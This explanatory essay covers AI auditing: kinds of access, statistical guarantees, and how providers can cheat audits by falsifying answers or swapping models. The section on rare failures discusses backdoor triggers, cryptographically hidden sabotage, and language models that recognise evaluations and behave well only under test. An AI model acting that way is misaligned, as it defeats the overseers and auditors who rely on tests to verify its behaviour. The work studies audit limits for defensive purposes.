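# What an auditor needs beyond black-box access for an AI audit to give guarantees

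## Audits, kinds of access and kinds of guarantee

An AI audit is an independent check on whether an AI system does what someone expects of it, done to hold the company behind the system accountable. Banks use AI systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and social media companies to choose which posts people see. Most of these companies keep the workings secret, so regulators, journalists, auditing firms and groups of users test the systems from outside. How much a test proves depends on what the company lets the tester see and whether the company behaves honestly during the test.

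Le Merrer and Tredan note in *Fade to grey* (2026) that research on audits has mostly taken that honesty for granted. A smaller literature drops the assumption. In the doctoral thesis *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box* (2026), Godinot asks what an auditor can still conclude when the company may cheat, and supplies much of the vocabulary for the problem.

### The parties and a worked example

Godinot's setting has three parties. The provider hosts the AI system and sells its answers, whether or not it built the system. The users include both people who query the system and people who are only subject to its decisions, such as loan applicants. The auditor acts on the users' behalf, because a single user rarely has the money or expertise to investigate a suspicion.

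An audit needs a definite target and an expectation that someone has spelled out. Suppose the target is a bank's loan system, meaning the whole pipeline from application to decision, with any fixed rules that surround the trained model. The expectation is that the bank approves applicants from two groups, A and B, at similar rates. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the approval rate in one group minus the approval rate in the other. The auditor sends in twenty applications, ten from each group. These twenty are the audit set. The bank approves seven applicants from group A and four from group B:

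gap = 7/10 − 4/10 = 0.3

The auditor has fixed a tolerance beforehand, say 0.1 in either direction, so the bank fails.

Demographic parity is a crude measure because it ignores whether the applicants would have repaid. Equalized odds, another measure, compares the two groups only among people with the same true outcome. A provider with a say in the choice of metric can pick one on which its system does well. Much of the formal work on dishonest providers still uses demographic parity because it keeps the mathematics simple.

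### What an auditor can see

Godinot sorts what a provider might disclose into three columns, each of which starts from nothing.

| Data | Predictions | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Aggregate statistics | Bare answers | Hypothesis class |
| Training set | Scores for each possible answer | Weights |
| User logs | Explanations | Training objective |

For the bank, a bare answer is "approve" or "refuse", and a score might be a 62 per cent probability of approval. The hypothesis class is the set of all models the bank could have trained, for example all decision trees of depth eight. The weights are the numbers that specify the model it did train, and the training objective is the quantity that the training procedure is designed to minimise. User logs record what real customers submitted and what they got back. The columns list examples, and access to one item doesn't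 imply access to the others. For instance, a bank can hand over its logs and withhold its training set.

What the auditor may do with an item matters as much as the item. Godinot distinguishes four forms of interaction:

- **Sampling:** whoever controls the item draws a case at random and returns it, or returns the system's answer to it.
- **Conditional sampling:** the auditor names a subset, say applicants under thirty, and receives a random case from that subset.
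- **Querying:** the auditor writes an application of its own and receives the answer.
- **Full access:** the auditor has the entire dataset and the model's weights.

The auditor has to trust the provider to draw the sample at random. Godinot cites proofs that a provider can easily pick a subset of its data that makes an unfair system look fair and that the auditor cannot distinguish from the full set with a standard statistical test.

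The common names for kinds of access fit onto this grid, though not perfectly. With black-box access, the auditor can query the model and see only its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the other kinds. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as scores or the activity of single neurons. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model. The auditor can read the weights and compute gradients (how the output shifts when the input or the weights change slightly). They can also fine-tune the model (train it further), for instance to bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run all of these procedures but cannot copy the weights.

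Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about how the provider built and uses the system: training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. Godinot's grid covers some of this under the training set, the user logs and the training objective, but it has no place for code, documentation or internal test results.

The terms are not quite standard. Godinot's thesis uses "white-box" for full access to everything in the grid, including training data, while Casper and colleagues use it only for access to the system itself. The narrower sense is more useful because an auditor may well have the weights but know nothing about the data, or the reverse. An auditor with only outside-the-box access cannot even run test questions on the system.

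People disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing tends to miss rare failures, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues think black-box access is often more than enough. They compare it to crash-testing a car, where the tester learns how the car behaves without taking the engine apart. They consider training data a poor substitute because the same data can produce both a fair hiring system and a discriminatory one. The crash-test comparison holds as long as the system tested is the same one that customers use. When a provider runs the software on its own computers, the auditor usually has only the provider's word that it is.

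### Three guarantees and two ways to cheat

"The audit found a gap of 0.3" can support three quite different claims.

One kind of guarantee is accuracy, which means that the estimate is close to the true gap for the answers the auditor is collecting. Twenty applications, ten from each group, are too few for an accurate estimate. If the true approval rates were 70 and 40 per cent, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance deviations) would be about 0.21. With 200 applicants in each group, it would fall to about 0.05. A larger sample only helps if it resembles the people who actually apply, and an outside auditor often has no good way to check that.

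Another is faithfulness, which means that the auditor gets the answers that users would get. Under Godinot's definition, a provider has manipulated an audit if the auditor's view of the system differs from the users' view on even one input. The definition assumes that the system always returns the same answer to the same input. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so applying the definition to them would require comparing how often the auditor and users get each answer.

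The remaining claim is persistence, meaning that the result still holds next month. A provider may retrain its model for ordinary reasons. The applicants can also change, which makes an old result stale even if the model stays the same. Providers don't always announce changes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

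A dishonest provider can attack faithfulness by answering falsely during the audit without changing the model that serves its customers. In the loan example, the bank recognises the auditor's twenty applications and changes two refusals in group B to approvals. Group B now has six approvals out of ten, so the gap is 0.1 and the bank passes, although it treats real applicants from group B as before.

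Godinot and colleagues work out the general price of this trick. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by one divided by the size of that group, so a change in the smaller group has the larger effect. To pass, the provider must therefore change at least

(true gap on the audit set − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. For the bank that is (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2. The number stays tiny in bigger audits. With 400 applications split evenly between the groups, a bank that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 needs to falsify only two answers. Lopsided audit sets make cheating cheaper still.

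An auditor is rarely hard to recognise. Regulators tend to announce their audits, and Godinot lists other signs, such as well-known test datasets, the auditor's IP address and unusual query patterns.

The provider can instead attack persistence by answering truthfully during the audit and changing the model afterwards. Suppose the bank passes with a fair model, then replaces it with one that gives the same twenty answers but refuses far more people from group B among other applicants. An auditor who repeats the twenty applications will notice nothing. How different the new model can be depends on the set of models available to the bank, called the hypothesis class. Some researchers therefore want auditors to learn this class, though that helps little when the class is flexible.

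Full access would not automatically stop either kind of cheating. Godinot asks how an auditor who can inspect everything would know that it is inspecting the real system and not a sandbox, a copy set up for the audit.

### Documented mismatches

The best evidence about intent concerns Meta. In 2024, Japanese regulators were judging how Meta handled scam ads by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents that Reuters later obtained (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. According to one memo, they found fewer than a hundred in a week and none in the last four days. Staff wrote that they wanted problem ads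 to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", and Meta went on to use the tactic in other countries, with a keyword list for each. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that removing scam ads was misleading, and pointed out that the deletions also took them off the platforms.

Stone is partly right. The regulators and the public saw the same search results, so on Godinot's strict definition Meta did not answer falsely. But the results did not accurately represent all the advertising on the platforms. The regulators were treating a handful of searches as a sample of it, and Meta cleaned that sample much more thoroughly than the rest. It is as if the bank really did lend to two more people from group B, both among the auditor's twenty, and changed nothing for anyone else.

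TikTok's research API, which gives researchers data on public videos, clearly omits some of them, but there is no evidence of a motive. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) took about 260,000 videos from usage data donated by TikTok users and looked each of them up. Roughly one in eight was publicly visible but missing from the API. Some omissions were systematic. The API left out videos by Canadian creators, which TikTok's documentation discloses, as well as advertisements and some of TikTok's own announcements. The researchers found no reason for the absence of nearly 15,000 other videos, and they state that they are not accusing the platform of wrongdoing.

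For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran artificial accounts during two election campaigns, recorded every post in the accounts' feeds, and then tried to retrieve the same posts through the access that platforms give researchers. They got about 75 per cent of the posts from TikTok and 50 per cent from Instagram. The missing posts are weaker evidence of concealment than they first appear. When the researchers rechecked the TikTok posts, between 18 and 23 per cent had gone offline within weeks, so ordinary deletion may explain much of the shortfall there. A published rule explains a large part of the Instagram shortfall. For much of the study, Meta gave full data access only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and about half the posts in the feeds came from smaller accounts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude about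 2.5 per cent of the posts.

At the last recheck, only 54 per cent of the political TikTok posts were still online, against 79 per cent of the others. Even if the posts disappeared for innocent reasons, anyone who used the API to study what voters had seen would have worked from a skewed sample.

The third case involves a language model, Meta's Llama 4. When Meta released it in April 2025, the company advertised that one version, Maverick, had scored highly on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by having visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers. The model that earned the score was not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. AI News reported that when LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older rivals.

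Meta partly disclosed the difference. Its launch text, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena had no specific rule against customised models. The one later remark on intent from inside the company came from Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. His remark, relayed in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, concerns Llama 4's benchmarks in general rather than LMArena specifically.

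LMArena's own practices made things worse. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the release, and found that LMArena let a few favoured companies publish only the scores they liked. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about two standard errors above the variant's true level. They also found that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version of a model was the one offered to the public. LMArena therefore had both an accuracy problem and a faithfulness problem, and more votes from visitors would have solved neither.

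### The least information

Full disclosure is hard to obtain and can expose trade secrets, and a provider willing to falsify answers may falsify documents too. Godinot therefore asks what minimum information, beyond black-box answers, an audit needs to give a meaningful guarantee. Cen and colleagues ask much the same question about access.

The minimum an auditor needs may differ for each guarantee. Accuracy might require only a larger and more representative set of applications, provided the bank answers honestly. Faithfulness requires evidence that the bank cannot tailor to the audit. Candidates include decisions that real customers report and cryptographic proofs about the model. Persistence requires some reason to believe that the bank could not keep twenty answers fixed and change all the others.

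## What queries alone can guarantee

If a provider is honest, an auditor can measure a parity gap from a few thousand yes-or-no answers without knowing anything about the model. This works only if the auditor gets the same answers customers would get and the audit set is a random sample of the people the system decides on.

### Measuring an honest provider

Suppose the bank answers truthfully and the auditor draws n applicants at random from group A and n from group B. Each approval in group A adds 1/n to the measured gap, and each approval in group B subtracts 1/n. The measured gap is therefore a sum of 2n independent terms.

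Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum is likely to stray from its expected value. In the form given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, the chance of missing by t or more is at most

2 exp(−2t² / sum of the squared ranges)

where a term's range is the distance between its smallest and largest possible values. Here every range is 1/n, so the squared ranges add up to 2n × 1/n² = 2/n, which gives

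chance of an error of t or more ≤ 2 exp(−nt²)

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/t². With t = 0.05, that is 3.689/0.0025, which rounds up to 1,476 applicants per group, or 2,952 queries in all.

This figure is cautious because it holds whatever the true approval rates are. The usual normal approximation gives about 770 per group at worst. Godinot and colleagues use a looser inequality that treats each group's rate separately, and their formula gives 3,506. Under all of these formulas, a smaller error requires many more applicants. The Hoeffding bound requires nearly 37,000 per group for an error of 0.01. Sampling from the whole applicant pool instead of drawing equal numbers from each group also increases the number needed. If group B makes up a tenth of all applicants, the total for an error of 0.05 rises from 2,952 to about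 8,200.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or type, so the same number of queries works for a small decision tree and for a large language model that approves or refuses loans, even one that answers partly at random. Access to the model's internals adds little to an estimate of the parity gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had a second neural network estimate each one's parity gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Showing this network the classifier's scores and internal activity cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating network was reasonably large. The classifiers had only five input features, so the exact numbers may not carry over to bigger systems. Internal access should still add little there, because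 the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

An auditor can also use fewer queries by choosing them well. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) audited two language-model systems that return a score for each text. One flagged hate speech, and the other matched biographies to professions. They measured how much better each system ranked texts from one group than from another. Their method trains two stand-in models that both reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most.

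For hate speech, the method brought the average error below 0.02 after 144 queries, while random sampling within groups needed 5,956. For the biographies, which the researchers ran through the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, the reduction was much smaller, from 212 queries to 148 for an average error of 0.05. (These counts are not comparable with the 2,952 above, which is the number needed for 95 per cent confidence and not just a low average error.) Besides queries, the auditor needs a large pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, and stand-ins that can imitate the audited system reasonably well.

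Random sampling requires access to the distribution of inputs (the mix of cases the system really handles). *P2NIA* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of fairness implicitly assume this access, which permission to query does not provide.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes turning an estimate with a margin of error into a verdict through a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for choosing between two claims on noisy evidence. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong. Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof.

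The result of an audit can depend on which presumption the auditor starts with. Suppose the auditor sends the bank 200 applications from each group, for a standard error of about 0.05, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly overturning the presumption. The presumption then stands unless the measured gap is at least about 0.08 beyond the tolerance of 0.1.

| The auditor presumes that the bank | Burden of proof | The bank passes if the measured gap is |
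|---|---|---|
| complies | on the auditor | below about 0.18 |
| does not comply | on the bank | below about 0.02 |

A bank with a measured gap of 0.1 across 400 answers passes under one presumption and fails under the other. More queries narrow the range of measured gaps where the two presumptions give different results. With 2,952 queries, that range is about 0.07 to 0.13.

Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify the null hypothesis. This omission matters because a test is significant only when it rejects the null. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce a significant result. The presumption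 also affects how much data employers disclose, because an employer presumed to comply does best to release as little as possible, while one that must prove compliance has a reason to release plenty.

Running more tests weakens the guarantee. An auditor who runs twenty separate tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, can expect up to one false alarm from a fully compliant bank. Cen and Alur note this problem but do not try to solve it.

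The case for black-box access as the minimum is that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so only the trained model determines how the system behaves. Querying is the weakest form of access to that model. It exposes few trade secrets, and it lets the auditor test cases that have not come up yet and reuse the same test after the provider changes the architecture.

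They don't claim that queries are always enough. A model's answers reveal nothing about its developer's intentions, for example, which matter in much of US law. In the slides for a talk on the paper, *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, they acknowledge that black-box access alone can be "inefficient (or ineffective)". Their test also needs assumptions about how the evidence arose, such as where the inputs come from and perhaps what family of models the provider uses. They think an auditor checking hiring rates under the New York law needs the distribution of applicants, but probably no more than query access to the model.

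### O'Neil's defence

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist whose company audits algorithms, defends black-box audits less apologetically. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, she responds to the five limitations of such audits listed by Casper and colleagues.

She accepts three of them but argues that they don't matter. A black-box auditor can't study a system's components separately, but an auditor's job is to find out whether something is going wrong, not where. Black-box methods for explaining a model are unreliable, but in her view explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense anyway. Black-box results offer little help with repairs, but an auditor who also earned money from repairs would have a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues also worry that a system can pass a test for discrimination while its reasoning is flawed. O'Neil doesn't care about the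 reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests.

O'Neil also addresses the concern that an auditor might never think of some strange inputs. She says she looks at how the system treated actual people, using all the historical data she can get, rather than relying on invented inputs. She gets this data from companies that cooperate or through regulators that insist on it.

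Historical records would help, but using them goes beyond query access because they are user logs, which count as outside-the-box access. In the loan audit, they would show the real mix of applicants and the decisions the bank made when no auditor was asking, neither of which queries provide. The auditor still has to trust whoever supplies the records not to leave any out. Records also cover only what has already happened, so they cannot replace queries about new situations.

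### Behaviour that tests rarely reach

An accurate average can hide a rare failure. If a system goes wrong on one input in a thousand, an audit of 2,952 queries may measure its parity gap very well and still miss the fault. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how much this can matter when a model behaves badly only in some special context, called the trigger. The main result uses four quantities:

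- **ε** is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger.
- **δ** is the share of inputs in real use that contain it.
- **L** is how much worse the model does on trigger inputs, measured as average loss on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **m** is the number of tests.

Srivastava assumes that the tester sees only outputs and has no sample of inputs from real use. On inputs without the trigger, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. On inputs with the trigger, the two behave so differently that a single hit gives the unsafe model away. If the tester draws test inputs at random, then for at least one of the two models the expected error in the estimated risk is at least

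(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that all m tests miss the trigger. When they do, the tester has seen the same behaviour from both models and must give both the same estimate, although their true risks differ by δL. Any single estimate therefore has an average error of at least δL/2 over the two models, though the proof uses the weaker bound δL/4.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that meets snow in few of its tests. Suppose one test scene in a thousand has snow, an unsafe car mishandles 80 per cent of snowy scenes and no others, and its owner lives where half of all scenes are snowy. The unsafe car will mishandle 40 per cent of the scenes it meets there, and a safe car will mishandle none. After 100 random tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that the tester has seen no snow. The bound is (0.5 × 0.8/4) × 0.905, so for one of the cars the tester's estimate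 of the failure rate is off by at least nine percentage points on average.

More tests make a hit more likely. Srivastava shows that 2,996 tests are enough for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit when ε is 0.001. For a trigger that occurs once in a million test inputs, the number is about three million.

None of this contradicts the Hoeffding bound. If the tests were a fair sample of real use, ε would equal δ and the guaranteed error would be at most εL/4, which is tiny when ε is small. The large errors arise when the audit set does not resemble the cases the system will handle. Even a fair sample would be inadequate for an audit that has to rule out a single catastrophic failure, because the auditor is not trying to estimate an average.

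There is also an obvious way to beat the snow example: ask for snow. An auditor with black-box access can choose the inputs, and the bound above covers only testers who draw them at random. To deal with cleverer testers, Srivastava scatters the trigger over the inputs with a random hash function, so that there is no pattern to guess and every new query has the same chance ε of hitting it. The guaranteed error is then only

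(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same ε, L and m as before, that comes to about 0.0002. Real users now hit the scattered trigger as rarely as the tester does, so the true risk is small and the tester can't underestimate it by much. This theorem is therefore not much cause for alarm for a tester who is free to choose.

Srivastava uses cryptography to restore the large gap. Suppose the trigger is the solution to a puzzle that only someone with a secret key can solve, and every input in real use carries a solution. A tester without the key could not feasibly construct one, so the model would look safe in every test and misbehave in every real case. The argument relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fits deliberate sabotage better than a flaw that arises by accident in training. It also depends on keeping real inputs away from the tester, because an auditor with the kind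 of records O'Neil uses could set off the trigger by replaying a single real input.

Srivastava constructed these worst cases for the proofs and notes that they don't show how typical trained models behave. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026), which studies agents that choose actions, helps to separate the hard cases from the easy ones. The number of samples an auditor needs grows in proportion to the number of places where a trigger could be, and it grows further when each answer is noisy and carries little information. An audit becomes hard when each possible fault leaves traces in very few places, and a large number of possible behaviours isn't enough by itself. In one of the paper's test environments, agents could take many equally good routes through a grid, but an auditor could still tell them apart easily because local queries revealed structure that the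 routes shared.

For language models, the most worrying context is one in which the model is not being tested. A model that recognises evaluations and behaves well in all of them has ε = 0, and Srivastava's bound then stays at δL/4 however many tests the auditor runs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that more sampling cannot in general establish how a model is disposed to behave if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The paper includes a working example based on an open-weights model and made with modest resources. Here the auditor receives the model's true outputs, but the test inputs differ detectably from ordinary use. An auditor could in principle fix this with tests that look just like ordinary use.

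### False answers

That remedy doesn't help if the provider recognises the auditor and changes the answers. The audit set may still be a perfect random sample, but the assumption that the provider answers honestly no longer holds.

Under the formula of Godinot and colleagues, changing two answers is enough to hide an excess of 0.01 on a balanced audit set of 400. The number of changes needed grows in proportion to the audit set, so hiding the same excess on the 2,952 queries of the Hoeffding calculation takes 15 changes, still about half a per cent of the answers. A larger sample doesn't expose the changes either, because the margin of error shrinks around the false gap just as it would around the true one.

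Cen and Alur rule this out by assumption. They point out that people in a hiring department could easily misreport how they would judge an application, whereas the results of a black-box AI audit are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That holds only if the auditor runs the model, because a provider that runs it has the same motive to misreport as the hiring department. They do mention manipulation-proof audits at the end of their paper as a further concern for auditors.

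Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot the false answers by looking at them, using 1,500 more small classifiers. They simulated a provider that receives a query about one case and returns the model's answer for another. The substitute was the most similar case that the model decided the opposite way with about the same confidence. They then trained a neural network to tell honest answers from false ones on classifiers outside its training data.

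When the network saw only the query and the yes-or-no answer, it did no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it had trained on. It improved when it could also see scores and internal activity. According to the researchers, it failed without them because an "approve" alone doesn't indicate which application it belongs to. To notice a mismatch, the network would have had to learn the classifier itself.

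The experiment somewhat underestimates auditors, because the network judged each answer separately, while a real auditor can compare many answers from the same bank. Known true answers or hidden questions would also help, but both require more than ordinary queries. With the answers alone, the auditor can only check whether some model the bank might plausibly have trained would give all of them. The result depends on which models the auditor considers plausible.

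## How knowing the hypothesis class can help

An auditor can narrow down the plausible models by learning what type of model the bank uses. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much this helps against a provider that answers truthfully during the audit and changes its model afterwards. Their framework addresses those later changes but doesn't protect against false answers.

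### The terms of the audit

Before the audit, the provider declares its hypothesis class. After the audit, it may switch to any model in the class that gives the same answers on the audit set. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the auditor could repeat its queries later and would notice a changed answer.

The version space is the set of models in the class that agree with every answer so far. It contains the provider's current model and every model the provider could switch to unnoticed. Each new answer removes the models that would have answered differently. The parity diameter is the largest difference in demographic parity gap between any two models in the version space.

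For a chosen margin ε, the audit should meet two requirements:

- **Fidelity:** the estimate lies within ε of the current model's gap. This is another name for accuracy.
- **Manipulation-proofness:** the estimate lies within ε of the gap of every model in the version space.

The current model belongs to the version space, so manipulation-proofness implies fidelity. Once the parity diameter is 2ε or less, the auditor can stop and report the midpoint between the largest and smallest parity gaps in the version space.

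The auditor must know the mix of applicants as well as the hypothesis class to work out the gap of a model it has never queried. Yan and Zhang assume the auditor knows this mix, for instance from a large pool of applications that show each applicant's group but not the bank's decision.

### A bank with a single cutoff

Suppose the bank declares that it approves everyone whose income reaches some cutoff. The auditor knows that incomes are spread evenly from 40,000 to 120,000 in group A and from 0 to 80,000 in group B, so the cutoff is the only unknown.

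| Cutoff | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 40,000 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 60,000 | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 80,000 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |

The auditor wants an error of at most 0.05, so it can stop when the parity diameter falls to 0.1. It asks about an applicant with an income of 32,000, whom the bank refuses, and then about one with 88,000, whom the bank approves. The cutoff must lie between these incomes, and every cutoff in that range gives a gap between 0.4 and 0.5. The auditor can therefore report 0.45 after two queries, without locating the cutoff more precisely.

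If the bank's cutoff is 20,000, the auditor needs three queries. The bank approves an income of 32,000, refuses 16,000 and approves 24,000, so the gap must be between 0.2 and 0.3. With the right choice of queries, no cutoff takes more than four.

An auditor that knows the class but picks applicants at random has to keep drawing until it gets incomes close to the cutoff on both sides. If the cutoff is 20,000 and the auditor draws equally from both groups, it needs 92 applicants for a 95 per cent chance of reducing the diameter to 0.1. An auditor that ignores the class needs 2,952 queries, by the Hoeffding calculation, and learns nothing about what the bank could do next.

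The guarantee covers only the gap. After the two-query audit, the bank could raise its cutoff from 40,000 to 80,000. It would then refuse everyone in group B and half of group A, and the gap would still be 0.5.

### Three ways to choose the queries

Random sampling can produce a manipulation-proof audit if the sample is large enough to represent every model in the class at once. The Hoeffding bound covers one model at a time. With |H| models in the class, the chance that the sample misjudges at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor therefore needs

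n ≥ ln(40 × |H|)/ε²

applicants per group. With a million models and ε = 0.05, that comes to 7,002 per group, against 1,476 for a single model. Any model that repeats the audit answers has the same gap on the audit set, and for every model in the class that figure is now within 0.05 of the true gap. The provider can't switch to a model whose gap is far from the reported one.

Yan and Zhang's second algorithm chooses each query in the light of the answers so far. It relies on a function that gives the number of further queries needed in the worst case, starting from a version space V:

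- Cost(V) = 0 if the parity diameter of V is at most 2ε
- Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]) otherwise

Here x is a possible query, y is a possible answer, and V[x, y] contains the models in V that answer y to x. The formula describes a game in which the auditor picks the query that will leave it with the least work, and an opponent picks the answer that will leave the auditor with the most. The opponent can only give an answer that some model in V would give. In the cutoff example, the formula gives a value of four for the whole class.

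An auditor that plays this game perfectly never needs more than Cost(H) queries, and Yan and Zhang prove that no other deterministic strategy (one that makes no random choices) has a better worst case. They also show that Cost(H) is at most on the order of log|H|/ε², the rate for random sampling. It can be much lower when nearly identical models disagree on only a small part of the inputs, because it then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε².

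Nobody can expect to compute this function for a realistic class, because the auditor would have to look ahead through every query, answer and follow-up. Even approximating it is hard. Yan and Zhang prove that an efficient method of approximating Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H|, about 4 for a million models, would yield surprisingly fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists doubt that such algorithms exist. The proof links the cost to finding the shallowest decision tree that sorts a set of objects, a problem already known to be hard.

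Their third algorithm avoids the function by repeatedly training models of the declared type:

1. A learning procedure guesses the provider's model from the answers so far.
2. Among the models that agree with the guess on a draft set of queries, a training procedure finds the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest.
3. If these gaps differ by more than 2ε, the algorithm adds inputs on which either model departs from the guess, and returns to step 2.
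4. Otherwise, the auditor sends the draft set to the provider. If all the answers match the guess, the audit is over. If not, the learning procedure makes a new guess.

The number of queries is at most of the order of

Cost(H) × M × log(|H| × M/δ) × log|X|

where M is the largest number of wrong guesses the learning procedure can make, δ is the accepted risk of failure, and |X| is the number of possible inputs. M can be as low as log₂|H|, which is about 20 for a million models. With 10,000 possible applicants and a 5 per cent risk, the extra factors still multiply Cost(H) by about 3,600, before any constant that the formula leaves out. The theorem therefore doesn't promise that this algorithm will beat random sampling in an audit of ordinary size.

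### When the class helps and when it doesn't

The most favourable case in the paper is a linear rule, which adds up weighted features and approves anyone whose total is high enough. If the auditor knows that each group's features follow a normal distribution, and knows its parameters, it can search along one feature at a time for the point where the decision flips. With ten features and an error of 0.01, Yan and Zhang's procedure takes about 560 queries, while the Hoeffding bound requires nearly 74,000. The procedure is deterministic, so any other linear rule that gave the same answers would have led to the same estimate, which makes the result manipulation-proof within the class. However, the auditor has to invent applicants with quite unnatural features, and the provider has to return decisions on them.

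At the other extreme, Yan and Zhang consider a class that allows any combination of decisions for the members of one group. An auditor can estimate the gap to within 0.25 with a few random queries. But until the auditor has queried more than half of the group, the provider can find a model that is consistent with the answers so far and whose gap differs by at least 0.5. A manipulation-proof audit therefore needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the group. Godinot and colleagues later proved that no strategy does better than random sampling for classes this flexible.

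A flexible class makes even plain fidelity harder. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Once the VC dimension reaches about 1/ε², there are populations and models for which random sampling is within a constant factor of the best possible method. For an error of 0.025, that threshold is about 1,600, while a linear rule with ten features has a VC dimension of 11.

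### Tests on student and court data

Yan and Zhang tried their third algorithm on two small datasets. One contains school students' results, with female and male students as the groups. The other contains the records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica used to investigate COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Its groups were Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. Both audited models were logistic regressions, a kind of linear rule. Yan and Zhang compared the algorithm with random sampling and with CAL, a standard method of learning a model by querying only inputs on which the remaining candidate models disagree.

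Their algorithm left the smallest parity diameter at every budget from 20 to 120 queries. CAL usually did at least as well as random sampling. When they measured the average error of the models left in the version space, one of the two adaptive methods generally beat random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other. This makes sense, since their algorithm aims to shrink the diameter rather than the average error. They found the extreme models with an approximate search, so the true diameters may be somewhat larger than the reported ones.

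Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, used a similar search to see how far a provider could raise the gap after an audit. On the student data, larger audit sets reduced the possible increase for both logistic regression and neural networks, but never eliminated it. The increase stayed below what they prove possible for a provider with no restriction on its models, so the hypothesis class did constrain the provider. Choosing cases near the model's decision boundary worked better than choosing at random, especially for neural networks. But an outside auditor couldn't copy that method, because it starts from the model's decisions on the entire dataset, and anyone who had those could calculate the gap directly.

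The computation required is a more basic obstacle. Yan and Zhang's algorithm has to repeatedly train models of the provider's type, which takes little computation for logistic regression but a great deal for a large neural network. In 2024, Godinot and colleagues knew of no implementation for larger models.

### Auditing without the original class

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) describes an auditor that does not use the hypothesis class. It needs only queries and realistic inputs with known groups. The method relies on the fact that any yes-or-no function of binary features is a weighted sum of simple patterns, one for each subset of the features. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so only a few patterns can have large weights.

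To find them, the auditor puts all the patterns in one bucket and splits it according to whether a pattern involves the first feature. It estimates the total squared weight in each half from the model's answers, discards any half below a threshold, and splits the rest on the next feature. With a threshold of 0.01, at most 100 buckets can remain after any round. The auditor then calculates the parity gap from the remaining large weights. It can also use them to calculate how often small changes to an input alter the decision.

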